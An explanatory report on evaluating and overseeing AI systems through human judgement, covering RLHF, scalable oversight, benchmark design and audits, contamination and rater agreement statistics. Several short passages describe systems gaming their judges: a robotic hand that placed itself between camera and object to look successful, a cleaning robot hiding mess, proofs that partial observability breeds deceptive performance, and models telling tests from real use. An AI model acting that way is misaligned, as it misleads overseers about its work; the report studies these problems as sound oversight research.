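# Testing and Supervising AI Systems with Human Feedback

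## Why testing and supervising AI both depend on human judgement

A language model is a computer program that produces text. Its developers first train it to predict the next word, or piece of a word, across a very large collection of documents, and it learns a great deal of grammar, fact and programming from this. That training does not make it do what a user asks. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that predicting the next word of a web page is a different objective from following instructions helpfully and safely. Models trained only to predict text often make up facts, produce abusive text or ignore the request. Someone therefore has to find out how a given model behaves and correct any bad behaviour. Both jobs depend largely on people's judgement of the output, because no formula measures how helpful an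 answer is.

An evaluation is a planned test of what an AI system can do or tends to do, with a stated way of scoring. Suppose a bank wants a model to answer customers' questions about mortgages. It might collect 300 such questions, ask its own advisers to answer each one, and count how often the model's answers match theirs. The advisers' answers are the reference answers, which the testers treat as correct when scoring the model's.

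Red teaming is a search for inputs or situations in which a system fails or does harm. A tester at the same bank might pose as a customer and try forty ways of getting the model to recommend a loan that the customer clearly cannot afford. Someone must still decide which of the forty replies are bad advice. According to Scale AI's *Test and Evaluation Vision*, a 2023 text from a company that sells human-made data and testing services, testers catalogue the failures and add them to a set of hard cases for later tests, and developers patch the model with further training.

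### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Much of that further training uses reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In reinforcement learning, a program tries things, receives a numerical score, and becomes more likely to do what scored well. In RLHF, the score comes from people, mostly indirectly.

Ouyang and colleagues, then at OpenAI, used the method to turn the language model GPT-3 into a version they called InstructGPT. They used a screening test to hire 40 contractors as raters, the term for people who are paid or asked to label, score or compare AI outputs. One of the team's example prompts, the text a user sends to the model, was a request for five ideas for regaining enthusiasm for a career. Raters wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the developers trained the model to imitate these demonstrations. The model then produced several answers to each of 33,000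 prompts, and raters ranked the answers to each prompt. The developers used these rankings to train a reward model, a second model that outputs a number predicting how much a rater would like an answer. Finally, the first model answered prompts from a set of 31,000 that raters had not labelled, the reward model scored the answers, and an optimisation algorithm adjusted the first model to raise its scores.

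*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), a survey by Stephen Casper and colleagues, gives the same procedure in symbols. In slightly simplified notation, a person $\mathcal{H}$ looks at an example $x_i$ from the model and gives feedback $y_i = f(\mathcal{H}, x_i, \epsilon_i)$, where $\epsilon_i$ stands for random noise in the response. The developers then choose the parameters $\phi$ of the reward model $r_\phi$ to minimise

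$$L(\phi) = K(\phi) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} d\big(y_i, r_\phi(x_i)\big).$$

Here $n$ is the number of examples, $d$ grows as the reward model's scores depart from what the person said, and $K$ is a regulariser, a term that keeps the fit from following every quirk of the data. Finally they adjust the parameters of the language model, from $\theta$ to $\theta'$, to maximise

$$J(\theta') = \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[ r_\phi(x) - P(x, \theta, \theta') \big],$$

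which is the average predicted reward of the new model's outputs $x$, minus a term $P$ that can penalise drifting too far from the model's starting point. The person $\mathcal{H}$ appears only in the feedback. From then on the reward model stands in for that person, and if raters reliably like a certain kind of wrong answer, the last step will tend to produce more of it.

The InstructGPT team then relied mainly on their raters again to test the result. Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model to the largest GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, give or take 3 points. In a preliminary check, raters who had supplied no training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate, so the gain probably didn't just reflect the tastes of the people who trained it. The check could not catch an error that both groups of raters would make. Ouyang and colleagues described the procedure as fitting the model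 to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their raters and researchers, and not to any broader notion of human values.

The mortgage test compares an output with an answer that a person wrote, the red-teamer's colleague compares it with a view of what counts as harm, and RLHF compares it with a model's estimate of what a rater would have said. An AI grader, a model that scores another model's outputs in place of a rater, belongs with RLHF because people write its instructions and its scores are only as good as their agreement with competent human ones. For some tasks, a computer can do the checking. In Go, for example, the rules determine who won. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) calls this an "algorithmic" training signal and adds that most useful tasks don't have one.

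### What a judge can lack

Human feedback works best where checking is much easier than doing. Almost anyone can confirm that 17 × 24 is 408, but specialists may need months to check a two-hundred-page proof, a large program can contain a fault that no reader notices, and a research plan may look sensible to everyone until the money has been spent. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) explicitly assumes that checking is easier than doing for "many tasks", but not for all. It gives yes-or-no questions as a counterexample, because a judge who cannot work out the answer has little else to go on. It, therefore, suggests also asking for an explanation, which is typically easier to check than to produce.

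People can sometimes judge work they could not do themselves, though they may need an explanation. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) notes that people can train a robot to do a backflip they could not control themselves, because they know a backflip when they see one. But an answer may have a flaw too subtle for a person to detect even after an explanation. Christiano and colleagues give the example of managing the security of a large computer network, where one person cannot take in enough of what is happening to say whether the system did well.

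A judge (the person or weaker model that gives the verdict) can fail at such tasks because they lack information, skill or time. Casper and colleagues treat these as separate problems, and fixing one may not help with another.

Human raters can misjudge a system because they lack information, even when they have enough skill. In an experiment that Casper and colleagues recount, raters watched two-dimensional pictures of a robotic hand that was supposed to grasp an object. The hand learned to move between the viewer and the object, which looked just like reaching for it in the pictures. The same raters would have spotted the trick at once from the side. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, proved conditions under which RLHF with a judge who sees only part of what happens is guaranteed to produce a system that makes its performance look better than it is, goes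 out of its way to make an impression, or both.

People can also misjudge a model's output because they lack the skill to check it. Casper and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Saunders and colleagues in which people checked a model's summaries of passages and missed over half of the critical errors. They had unlimited time, so haste cannot explain the missed errors.

Of the three problems, the shortage of time appears earliest in this literature. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei and colleagues, describes a hypothetical robot that cleans an office. Its owner cares about how happy they would be with the work after inspecting it closely for a few hours. Nobody can do that after every training run, so the robot learns from signals that are quicker to check, such as whether any dirt is visible. A robot that sweeps the mess under the rug does well on those signals. Real raters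 are often paid by the example, which rewards hasty work.

Judges who merely overlook things can also do more damage than one might expect, as a calculation by Casper and colleagues shows. Suppose answers of type A are always worth 1 to the rater. Answers of type B are worth 10 when the rater notices their merit, which happens 40% of the time, and seem worth 0 otherwise. The average recorded value of B is 4, four times that of A, but A wins 60% of direct comparisons, so a system trained on comparisons will learn to prefer A.

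In practice, the gaps in judges' time, information and skill overlap. A judge with a complete record but only ten minutes to read it effectively has an incomplete record. Researchers can separate the gaps by giving one group of judges the full record, giving another a whole day, and replacing a third with experts, then comparing whose accuracy rises. Casper and colleagues class missing time and missing information as "tractable", meaning that better practice within RLHF could address them, and missing skill as "fundamental", meaning that a full solution would no longer be RLHF. This may be a little optimistic about missing information. Lang and colleagues found that even when developers know exactly what the judge can and cannot see, and correct for it, the feedback sometimes still leaves it ambiguous what the judge wants. Showing the judge more can help, but it isn't always possible.

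The distinction also matters for interpreting experiments. Researchers can't easily remove a person's expertise, but they can hide a document, so they often study the skill gap by creating an information gap. The UK AI Security Institute's *Benchmark Design and Evaluation* agenda recommends this as a proxy. It is a sensible shortcut, but a method that helps a judge who has not read the document could still fail one who has read it without understanding it. Quoted evidence mostly supplies information. A critique that points to the faulty line saves the judge time, but it makes up for missing skill only if the judge can follow the criticism.

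### Scalable oversight

Scalable oversight, also called amplified oversight, refers to methods that let people supervise AI work they could not reliably check unaided. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues described the problem as how to train a system well when the correct judgement is available for only a small fraction of its attempts. Three proposals followed in 2018. Irving and colleagues proposed debate, in which two AI systems argue against each other before a human judge, in the hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Christiano and colleagues proposed amplification, in which a person splits a hard question into easier ones, gives those to copies of the current model, and combines the replies into an answer from which the model learns. Leike and colleagues proposed recursive reward modelling, in which systems already trained on human feedback help the user evaluate the next one.

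All three proposals are aimed at work beyond the judge's own abilities, and the definition of scalable oversight has shifted in the same direction. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, define it as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform us on most of the skills a task needs. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives this definition alongside the 2016 one. It reports no documented case of a leading AI company using such protocols in production, though some may have done so without publishing it. Its search also found no literature on extending human oversight to very large volumes of AI output, such as the code and experiments of automated AI research. Overseeing that much output raises the 2016 problem of limited time again, on a much larger scale.

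### What the research agendas ask for

Current programmes disagree, mostly implicitly, about how far to trust human judgement. In its 2023 text, Scale AI starts from the position that the best overall measures of a model's quality still require human experts. It divides testing into evaluation at set points, red teaming, and continuous monitoring of a model in use, with unusual cases sent to an expert. It also wants testing before release to be a cornerstone of any legislation. The company sells human data, expert red teaming and evaluation, so it would profit if others agreed. Its position may still be right, but readers should want support for it from a source with no commercial interest. In a later research overview, Scale AI moves towards combining expert and automated scoring, which it reports as matching human assessment in "up to 86%" of cases, a best result rather than an average.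 For scalable oversight, it proposes testing whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer, and splitting problems into parts that are worked on separately, so that a misleading account is harder to keep consistent.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, treats the people who judge AI outputs as a subject of research. According to UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*, the fund of that name has awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects; applications are closed, and a similar programme in 2026 is unlikely. Its backers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, and UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that OpenAI contributed £5.6 million. The part of the agenda on human supervision, UK AI Security Institute's *Cognitive Science*, assumes that the model has more knowledge than its raters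 and that the quality of its outputs is knowable in principle. It asks how to get good training signals from fallible people, including whether a rater's confident verdicts should count for more, whether discussion before rating helps, and whether extra time per item is worth getting fewer labels. It also asks whether raters assisted by a weaker AI system ignore it or over-rely on it, following it into errors they would otherwise have avoided. The companion agenda on benchmarks calls for a test of how well reward models judge research advice, where no single answer is verifiably right. It specifies that scores on the test should be uncorrelated with general progress in AI, presumably because a test on which every stronger model does better would reveal little about oversight.

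In *The Science of Trustworthy AI* (2026), Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder that also backs the Alignment Project, distinguishes cases where people can in principle verify an AI system's answer from cases where the system's abilities exceed theirs. For the latter, it asks for amplified oversight, both to provide training signals and to control systems in use. It excludes searches for ways around a model's safeguards unless the work bears on a basic science of robustness, which would rule out much commercial red teaming. Schmidt Sciences also warns that an evaluation may measure the wrong thing even where people can check the answers. It therefore asks for validity, the degree to which a score supports the claim made from it, as distinct from reliability, the degree to which repeating the measurement gives the same result. A bathroom scale that always reads three kilos heavy is reliable,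 even though its readings are wrong. The funder's 2026 call for proposals, with grants of up to $5 million or more, lists proposing an evaluation without a credible argument for its validity as a common reason for failure.

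## Deciding what a test measures and writing its questions

The kind of validity argument that Schmidt Sciences asks for begins before anyone writes a question. The designers of a test name the decision it has to inform, define the ability or tendency that matters to that decision, choose tasks that represent it, fix the scoring rule, and write down what a given score would and would not show. Designers who start with a convenient set of questions have to work out afterwards what those questions measure, and many never do. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, draft guidance that the US standards agency released for comment in January 2026, also puts setting objectives and choosing a benchmark before running any tests. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method that testers can run on many models.

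According to *Measurement to Meaning* (2025), designers should decide early whether their claim concerns a criterion or a construct. A criterion is something a tester can observe directly, such as whether a model adds up an invoice correctly. A construct is an abstract quality, such as reasoning or harmlessness, that a tester must infer from behaviour. Construct validity is the validity of a claim about a construct.

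### From "safe for medical advice" to a testable claim

Suppose a supplier tells a regional health service that its model "is safe for medical advice". No set of tasks could test this claim, because it covers every patient, illness and kind of harm. But the service only needs to decide whether the model could answer messages that adult patients send at night, which nurses answer now, without a nurse reading the reply first.

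The service most wants to prevent patients who need care that day from being told to wait. So it defines the tendency it wants to measure as telling adults to seek same-day care when their message describes a condition that needs it. This definition leaves out wrong doses, which would need a separate test.

The service draws 400 messages at random from last year's records to use as tasks, 200 from adults who needed same-day care and 200 from adults who did not. It doesn't use medical licensing exam questions because they set out the relevant findings in a doctor's words, and patients writing at midnight often leave those findings out. Doctors who can see what later happened to each patient supply the reference answers. The service also needs to check how far these doctors agree with one another.

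A reply to an urgent message fails if it does not send the patient to same-day care, however good the rest of it is. The service also counts unnecessary referrals among the other 200 messages, because otherwise a model that sent everyone to hospital would get full marks. It allows one attempt per message because a patient gets one reply. The number of attempts can greatly change a result. In *Benchmarks in Leipzig*, Stump, Calvo Cortes and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 attempt 100 research-level mathematics questions 20 times each. The model solved 44 questions at least once, but only 15% of its attempts were correct.

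Suppose the model misses 3 of the 200 urgent cases and the nurses had missed 5. The service can then claim that, on single messages from adults to this service, the model failed to refer 1.5% of urgent patients and the nurses 2.5%, though sampling error could easily account for the two-case difference. The test provides no evidence about children, longer conversations or doses, or about whether patients follow the advice. The service is also assuming that the model behaves in real use as it did in the test, but some models can distinguish tests from real use.

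### What published benchmarks leave out

Few published benchmarks are built with this much care. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) started from 46,114 articles in the proceedings of six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, and kept 2,189 whose titles or abstracts mentioned both benchmarks and language models. A small language model screened out irrelevant articles, leaving 522, and 29 expert reviewers cut these to 445 by hand. One reviewer then answered a fixed list of questions about each article's definitions, tasks, scoring and claims, and a second sorted the answers into simpler categories. A random 46 articles were reviewed twice. Agreement between the two reviews averaged 0.524, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect, so the percentages are approximate. The sample also misses benchmarks that companies release without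 peer review.

Most of the articles (78.2%) defined what they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. In 12.3%, the designers took their questions only from datasets that were easy to get, and in another 27.0% they took some of their questions from such datasets. Bean and colleagues give the example of a school mathematics competition that forbids calculators. Its problems use numbers chosen to make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on them would not predict how well the model handles large numbers. Just 16.0% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and only 53.4% offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what they claimed.

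The review makes eight recommendations. Designers should define the phenomenon they want to measure, measure only that, and choose a representative set of tasks. They should acknowledge the limits of any data they reuse and prepare for test questions leaking into training data. Once they have results, they should compare models statistically, analyse the errors, and justify their claim that the test is valid.

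Bean and colleagues apply the list to GSM8K, a widely used set of school word problems. They think it is a generally valid test of school mathematics but want more clarity when people treat its scores as evidence of "logical reasoning". A model can reason correctly and still make an arithmetic mistake, so they suggest letting it answer with an expression for the scoring program to calculate. Nobody had analysed the errors when the benchmark came out.

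Designers can also check a benchmark against other tests. Its scores should rise and fall with scores on tests of similar abilities (convergent validity) and much less with scores on tests of different abilities (discriminant validity). For example, something would be wrong with the health service's test if models' scores on it followed their spelling scores more closely than their scores on another test of medical urgency. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts both checks to 56 AI benchmarks.

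### How experts write questions, and how errors get in

In April and May 2026, 49 research mathematicians wrote questions for the Leipzig project. Each question needed a single, well-defined answer that a reader could not guess in a few tries. Five models attempted each question, and the organisers accepted it only if at most three got it right. The writer then had to write a full solution, which did not count towards the scoring. It was meant to make writers think their answer through, and in several cases writing it exposed a mistake. Contributors could also read one another's questions.

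They still missed some errors. A language model reviewed the collection and flagged 16 possible mathematical issues, which led to 12 mostly minor revisions and the removal of three questions. The writers later corrected four more answers, changing three of them to the answers GPT-5.5 Pro had given.

Keeping only the questions that models fail raises the proportion of questions with wrong reference answers. A model that answers such a question correctly is marked wrong, so the question looks very hard and is more likely to pass the filter. Careful review therefore matters most after filtering.

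In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked all 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of difficult questions from many academic fields. They confirmed only 668 as published, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Some questions were ambiguous, rested on a false fact or omitted a condition needed to solve them, and some reference answers were wrong, incomplete or too vague to score against. On the corrected version, the accuracy of eight models rose by an average of 7 to 10 percentage points. The team works at Alibaba, which develops models, and used models' answers to help find suspect questions. Experts made the final decisions, but part of the rise may come from checking most closely the questions where models' answers differed from the reference answers.

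Medical benchmarks have similar faults. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) describes an audit of 1,047 questions that ask for a clinical score from a patient's notes. An AI auditor reviewed each question five times and marked 279 as suspicious in at least four of the reviews. Some reference answers relied on details wrongly extracted from the notes or on a faulty scoring rule, and some questions could not be answered from the notes. Translation can also introduce errors, because a change in wording may change the correct answer. *Jais 3* (2026) reports that the developers of an Arabic-centric model removed 5.3% of 69,168 questions from the Arabic benchmarks they used, and 18.2% of those in one medical set.

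### What audits found, and where they looked

Programming benchmarks often have no reference answer, so they use automatic tests to determine whether to accept a solution. These tests are short programs that run the model's code and check what it does. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks from real repairs to open-source software. OpenAI selected them from 1,699 candidates after three experts had independently reviewed each one. For each task, the model receives a description of the fault and the code as it stood before the repair, but not the tests.

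OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a later audit of 138 of the benchmark's tasks. At least six engineers examined each task, and another team rechecked any flaw they reported. At least 59.4% of the 138 had serious flaws in the tests or the description. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct repair did not need. For example, one set of tests imports a function called "get_annotation", which the task description never mentions, so a model that repairs the fault without using that name fails. In a further 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the description did not specify. One description covers a single fault, but the original repair fixed three and the tests check all of them.

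OpenAI chose the 138 tasks because its o3 model had failed to solve them consistently in 64 runs, and tests that reject good work are likely to turn up among such tasks. About 82 of the 138 were faulty. That is 16% of the full 500, and the true share could be higher because the audit left out the other 362. Choosing tasks this way also misses tests so lax that wrong solutions pass, because those tasks look solved and never enter the sample.

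OpenAI did find lax tests when it audited SWE-bench Pro, the replacement it had recommended. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents inspected the flagged tasks and a researcher made the final judgement, finding 200 broken. Engineers also reviewed the flagged tasks, with five assigned to each, and counted 249 broken. These counts are 27.4% and 34.1% of the public tasks, so OpenAI estimates that about 30% are broken. The true share could be higher, because the estimate assumes that every task the filter passed is sound.

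The best models had scored 80.3% on the same 731 tasks. If the engineers were right, only 65.9% of the tasks were sound, so at least 14 points of that score came from broken tasks. Some of those points may come from tests that accept incomplete repairs, a flaw the engineers reported much more often than the agents did. OpenAI has since withdrawn its recommendation.

By contrast, the research organisation Epoch AI reviewed the whole of its FrontierMath benchmark. It had commissioned 350 original problems from expert mathematicians, who also vetted them. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reports that in May 2026 an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After human review, Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Those 147 problems make up 42% of the benchmark, but they include every problem in which Epoch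 addressed an error, and some of those errors may not have changed any model's score.

Auditors often choose which questions to check by looking for disagreement between models and the reference answer, but the reference answer can be correct in most of the questions flagged this way. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), this kind of filter flagged 1,140 cybersecurity questions. A second model checked 998 of them against authoritative sources and found the reference answer wrong in 238 and right in 653. The paper rightly does not apply this 23.8% error rate to the benchmarks as a whole. In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) look for questions with an odd pattern of right and wrong answers across many models, and report that up to 84% of the questions they flagged were faulty. An auditor who wants an error rate for the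 whole benchmark should also have experts review a random sample, including questions where every model's answer matches the reference answer.

### Contamination and private questions

Contamination occurs when a model has seen test questions or their answers during training. To check SWE-bench Verified for contamination, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, over 15 turns per task. Each model could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the task description for some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given only its ID number.

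Contamination can also hide faulty tests. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. One task's tests require a parameter called "edit_only", which the task description doesn't clearly ask for. In its written reasoning, the model recalled the parameter from a later version of the software. A model without that information would probably have failed, however good it was at programming.

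Developers can contaminate a benchmark unintentionally, because public questions spread across the web. To help prevent this, designers can put the files behind a password or add a canary string, a distinctive piece of text that lets developers find and exclude documents containing it. To detect contamination, they can write new questions of the same kind and see whether scores fall, as scores did for GSM8K.

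Checking dates also helps rule out that a model saw the solutions in training. For a newer test made of open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, Epoch AI checks that the models' training data ends before anyone solved the problems. A program verifies the proofs, so the test needs no reference answers. Each problem must still be translated correctly into the program's language, and Epoch AI concedes that errors may remain in the 18 translations it had AI produce.

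Keeping questions private protects them better, but then outsiders can't check them. Independent readers found faults in Humanity's Last Exam because they could read it. FrontierMath has only 12 public problems, and Epoch found the benchmark's errors in its own review. Some developers may also have access to private questions. OpenAI, for example, funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it. NIST has started a programme that tests models on data they have not seen, as PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports. This at least leaves the questions with a body that doesn't sell models. A reasonable compromise is to publish a representative sample, keep the rest private, and let independent experts audit the private part in confidence. A model that does much better on the public questions than on the private ones has probably seen the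 public ones.

### When to retire a test

A benchmark becomes less useful for comparing models once the best ones all score about the same. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest that the benchmark seems to allow. If the scores are indistinguishable but low, they call it stagnated, and better models may spread the scores out again. Their index compares the best score $s_1$ with the fifth-best $s_5$ on a test of $n$ questions:

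$$S = \exp\left[-\left(\frac{s_1 - s_5}{SE}\right)^2\right], \qquad SE = \sqrt{\frac{s_1(1-s_1) + s_5(1-s_5)}{\sqrt{n}}}.$$

An $S$ near 1 means that the gap is small compared with the noise. Of 60 benchmarks, 29 reached 0.7, the threshold for high saturation. That count depends heavily on the use of $\sqrt{n}$ instead of $n$, which the team chose so that very large benchmarks would not dominate. For example, with 400 questions and scores of 92% and 88%, $S$ is about 0.84 (high) using $\sqrt{n}$ but about 0.03 (low) using $n$. When the team switched to $n$ as a check, only 18.3% of benchmarks stayed in the same category, but their order stayed much the same, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the headline count of "nearly half".

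Akhtar and colleagues also conclude that keeping questions private does not prevent saturation, but only four of their benchmarks were private, too few to settle the question. They have better evidence that benchmarks with more questions are less saturated. They advise designers to decide in advance what will lead them to revise or retire a benchmark.

Models can reach high scores on a test quickly. On the Leipzig questions, the best score with one attempt per question rose from 44 to 91 out of 100 between May and September 2026, although the later models could search the web and run code. Stump and colleagues conclude that questions like these have reached their limits for the best models but are still informative for the others.

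Before retiring a test, its owners should read the answers that models still get wrong. Progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed to six points in six months, and the audit traced many of the remaining failures to faults in the tests. Owners can repair faulty questions, but they have to replace contaminated ones. If the test is valid and the failures are real but rare, the models have more or less mastered the task. Even then, the health service would have no reason to drop its test, because it needs to know whether a model misses urgent cases, and it can still learn that from a test that every candidate passes.

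## Collecting human judgements that can serve as a standard

If the health service's doctors mislabel which patients needed care that day, the model's test score will be wrong, even if the designers chose the messages well. Before relying on the doctors' labels, the service should know whether other competent people would have given the same ones, and whether the labels are right. It is fairly easy to check whether people agree on the labels, but often hard to check whether the labels are right.

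Most published studies give too little detail for readers to check how the human judgements were collected. Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, read 284 conference papers from 2024 and 2025 in which people evaluated long AI-written texts. They looked for 20 details that another team would need to repeat the work, such as the raters' instructions and pay. They would expect most studies to report 15 or 16 of these, but the median paper reported seven, even though they counted any mention, however little it said.

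### Choosing the raters

Researchers can hire crowd workers quickly and cheaply through websites that offer small paid tasks. A team can therefore collect many ratings from many kinds of people, which suits questions such as which of two replies is more pleasant to read. Clinicians are needed to judge whether a reply gives sound advice about chest pain. Specialists cost more, are hard to find, and may overlook the same things because of their shared training. A team can save money by having crowd workers judge the tone of replies and clinicians judge the advice.

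Among the papers in the review that described their raters, 50% used people the authors called domain experts, 31% used students and 13% used the authors, who may want a particular system to win. A job title is weak evidence that someone is good at a given rating task. A screening test, like the one the InstructGPT team gave its contractors, is better evidence if the people giving it know the right answers.

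### Scores, comparisons and rubrics

A rater can score each answer, say from 1 to 7. This takes one reading per answer and shows how good each answer is on its own, but one rater's 5 may be another's 3, and a tired rater's standards can drift. Comparing two answers side by side removes the need for a scale, but it doesn't show whether both answers are dangerous or how much better the preferred one is. Comparing every pair also takes more work, since ten models give ten answers to score for each question but 45 pairs to compare. For a firm requirement, such as sending an urgent patient to same-day care, a yes-or-no verdict is enough. Researchers have not settled on one format. Mei and colleagues found yes-or-no verdicts in 26% of the papers they reviewed, and pairwise comparisons, agreement scales and numerical scores in 21% or 22% each.

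A rubric breaks a verdict into named criteria with points attached. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) includes one for judging whether an assistant helps a student to learn. A reply starts with 10 points. It loses 7 for giving the final answer, 5 for giving a method that leaves the student nothing to think about, 4 for asking no guiding questions, 4 for leaving out necessary background, 2 for giving no direction for further learning, and 2 for a confusing explanation. For one model's reply to a statistics student, the deductions came to 18 points, so it scored the minimum of 0. Another model asked guiding questions, suggested an experiment and kept all 10 points. An AI grader applies this rubric, but a person could use it too.

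Rubrics tend to make raters more consistent, and they show which fault lowered the score. But someone has to write and test them, and raters may ignore a serious fault that isn't on the list. The weights must also be chosen carefully. Under this rubric, a reply that gives the answer away and asks no guiding questions loses 11 points, so further faults cannot lower its score.

### Instructions and a pilot

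Written instructions should define each label and settle borderline cases. For example, they should specify whether advice to see a doctor first thing in the morning counts as same-day care when the patient writes at 11 p.m. Designers will not think of every such case in advance, but they can find more with a pilot, in which several raters label the same small batch independently and then compare answers. The designers then revise the instructions and try them on a fresh batch. A pilot takes time and uses up some items, but this is much better than finding out after 10,000 ratings that half the raters understood a label differently. Only about half of the reviewed papers included any instructions, and 22% described a step to ensure quality, such as training or a pilot.

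Mei and colleagues took more care over their own review. They revised their questions over four rounds, then trained the readers for three weeks on ten papers, with individual feedback, and tested them on five more. Each reader then worked alone on a separate batch, and a lead author spot-checked 105 papers. Assigning each paper to one reader saved a great deal of labour, but the team's agreement figures therefore come from only five papers.

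### What agreement statistics measure

Suppose two raters label 100 of a model's answers as correct or incorrect.

| | Second rater: correct | Second rater: incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First rater: correct | 80 | 8 | 88 |
| First rater: incorrect | 7 | 5 | 12 |
| Total | 87 | 13 | 100 |

They agree on 85 answers, which sounds good. But both say "correct" most of the time, so they would often agree even if they labelled at random. Cohen's kappa allows for this. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected from two unrelated raters who use each label as often as these two do, then

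$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Here $p_e = 0.88 \times 0.87 + 0.12 \times 0.13 \approx 0.78$, so $\kappa \approx (0.85 - 0.78)/(1 - 0.78)$, or about 0.31 using the unrounded $p_e$. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance, so the raters achieved less than a third of the agreement possible beyond chance.

The table shows 20 answers that at least one rater called incorrect, but the raters agreed on only five of those. If the purpose of the test is to find bad answers, this disagreement matters more than the 80 answers they agreed were correct. Kappa also depends on how common each label is. Had the raters agreed on 43 correct and 42 incorrect answers, with the same 15 disagreements, agreement would still be 85% but kappa would be 0.70. It is therefore best to publish the whole table along with kappa. In their training test, Mei and colleagues report 81%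 agreement on yes-or-no questions with a kappa of 0.51, though a summary later in the same paper gives 73% and 0.54.

Cohen's kappa is for two raters who both label every item. Krippendorff's alpha handles any number of raters, missing ratings and ordered scales. It is

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e},$$

where $D_o$ is the average difference between two ratings of the same item, and $D_e$ is the average difference between two ratings drawn at random from the whole collection. For plain labels, a difference is 0 if they match and 1 if they don't. On a scale from 1 to 7, the team can make a gap between 2 and 6 count for more than one between 2 and 3. In the example, alpha is about 0.32.

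Kappa and alpha measure how much raters agree with one another, not whether they are right. If two doctors learned the same outdated dose, both will mark it correct, and kappa could be 1. To catch such errors, a team can mix in items whose answers it knows from another source, such as what later happened to the patient. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, also hid check questions among their items, but they chose ones on which nearly all earlier raters had agreed. These questions can identify inattentive raters but not mistakes that most raters make.

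### Why more raters help less than expected

Taking the majority verdict of several raters removes some individual slips. If five raters are each right 75.1% of the time and their errors are independent, the chance that at least three are right is

$$\sum_{k=3}^{5} \binom{5}{k}\, 0.751^k\, 0.249^{5-k} \approx 0.90.$$

Real raters can fall well short of this. In the fact-checking study *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), single ratings were right 75.1% of the time, and the majority vote of about 5.5 ratings was right only 80.6% of the time.

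One likely reason is that some items are hard for everyone. Suppose each rater is right 90% of the time on the easy 70% of items and 40% of the time on the other 30%. Each rater's overall accuracy is still 75%. A majority vote of five raters is right on 99% of the easy items but only 32% of the hard ones, or 79% overall, which is close to the real figure. Adding raters makes the majority less accurate on the hard items, because most raters get those wrong. With a very large crowd, overall accuracy would fall to 70%, below a single rater's 75%.

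Errors can also be correlated because raters rely on the same source. If all five raters consult the same misleading web page, their verdicts carry little more information than one. A sixth rater who reads the same page won't help much, but a specialist or a better source might. The UK AI Security Institute's agenda includes the idea of giving more weight to confident verdicts, but this can't correct errors on an item where every rater is confidently wrong.

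Extra ratings also use up the budget, since 600 ratings cover 600 items once, 200 items three times or 120 items five times. Training often works with noisy labels if there are enough of them, but a wrong reference answer in a test distorts every later score. One way to save money is to collect two ratings per item and a third only where they differ. In the example with 15 disagreements, this takes 215 ratings and gives the same majority labels as 300, because a third rater cannot outvote two who agree.

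### Settling disagreements, and leaving some unsettled

Adjudication means deciding on a final label when raters disagree. About 30% of the papers that Mei and colleagues read report how they did this. Of those, 38% took a majority vote, 24% averaged the ratings and 17% had a process for reaching consensus. A vote is quick, but it discards the judgement of a lone rater who noticed a serious flaw. A discussion gives that rater a chance to persuade the others, though they may defer to a senior or confident colleague instead. Sending disputed items to a specialist costs more and makes the standard depend on one person. Raters should record their verdicts before any discussion, because agreement measured afterwards doesn't show whether they would have agreed independently.

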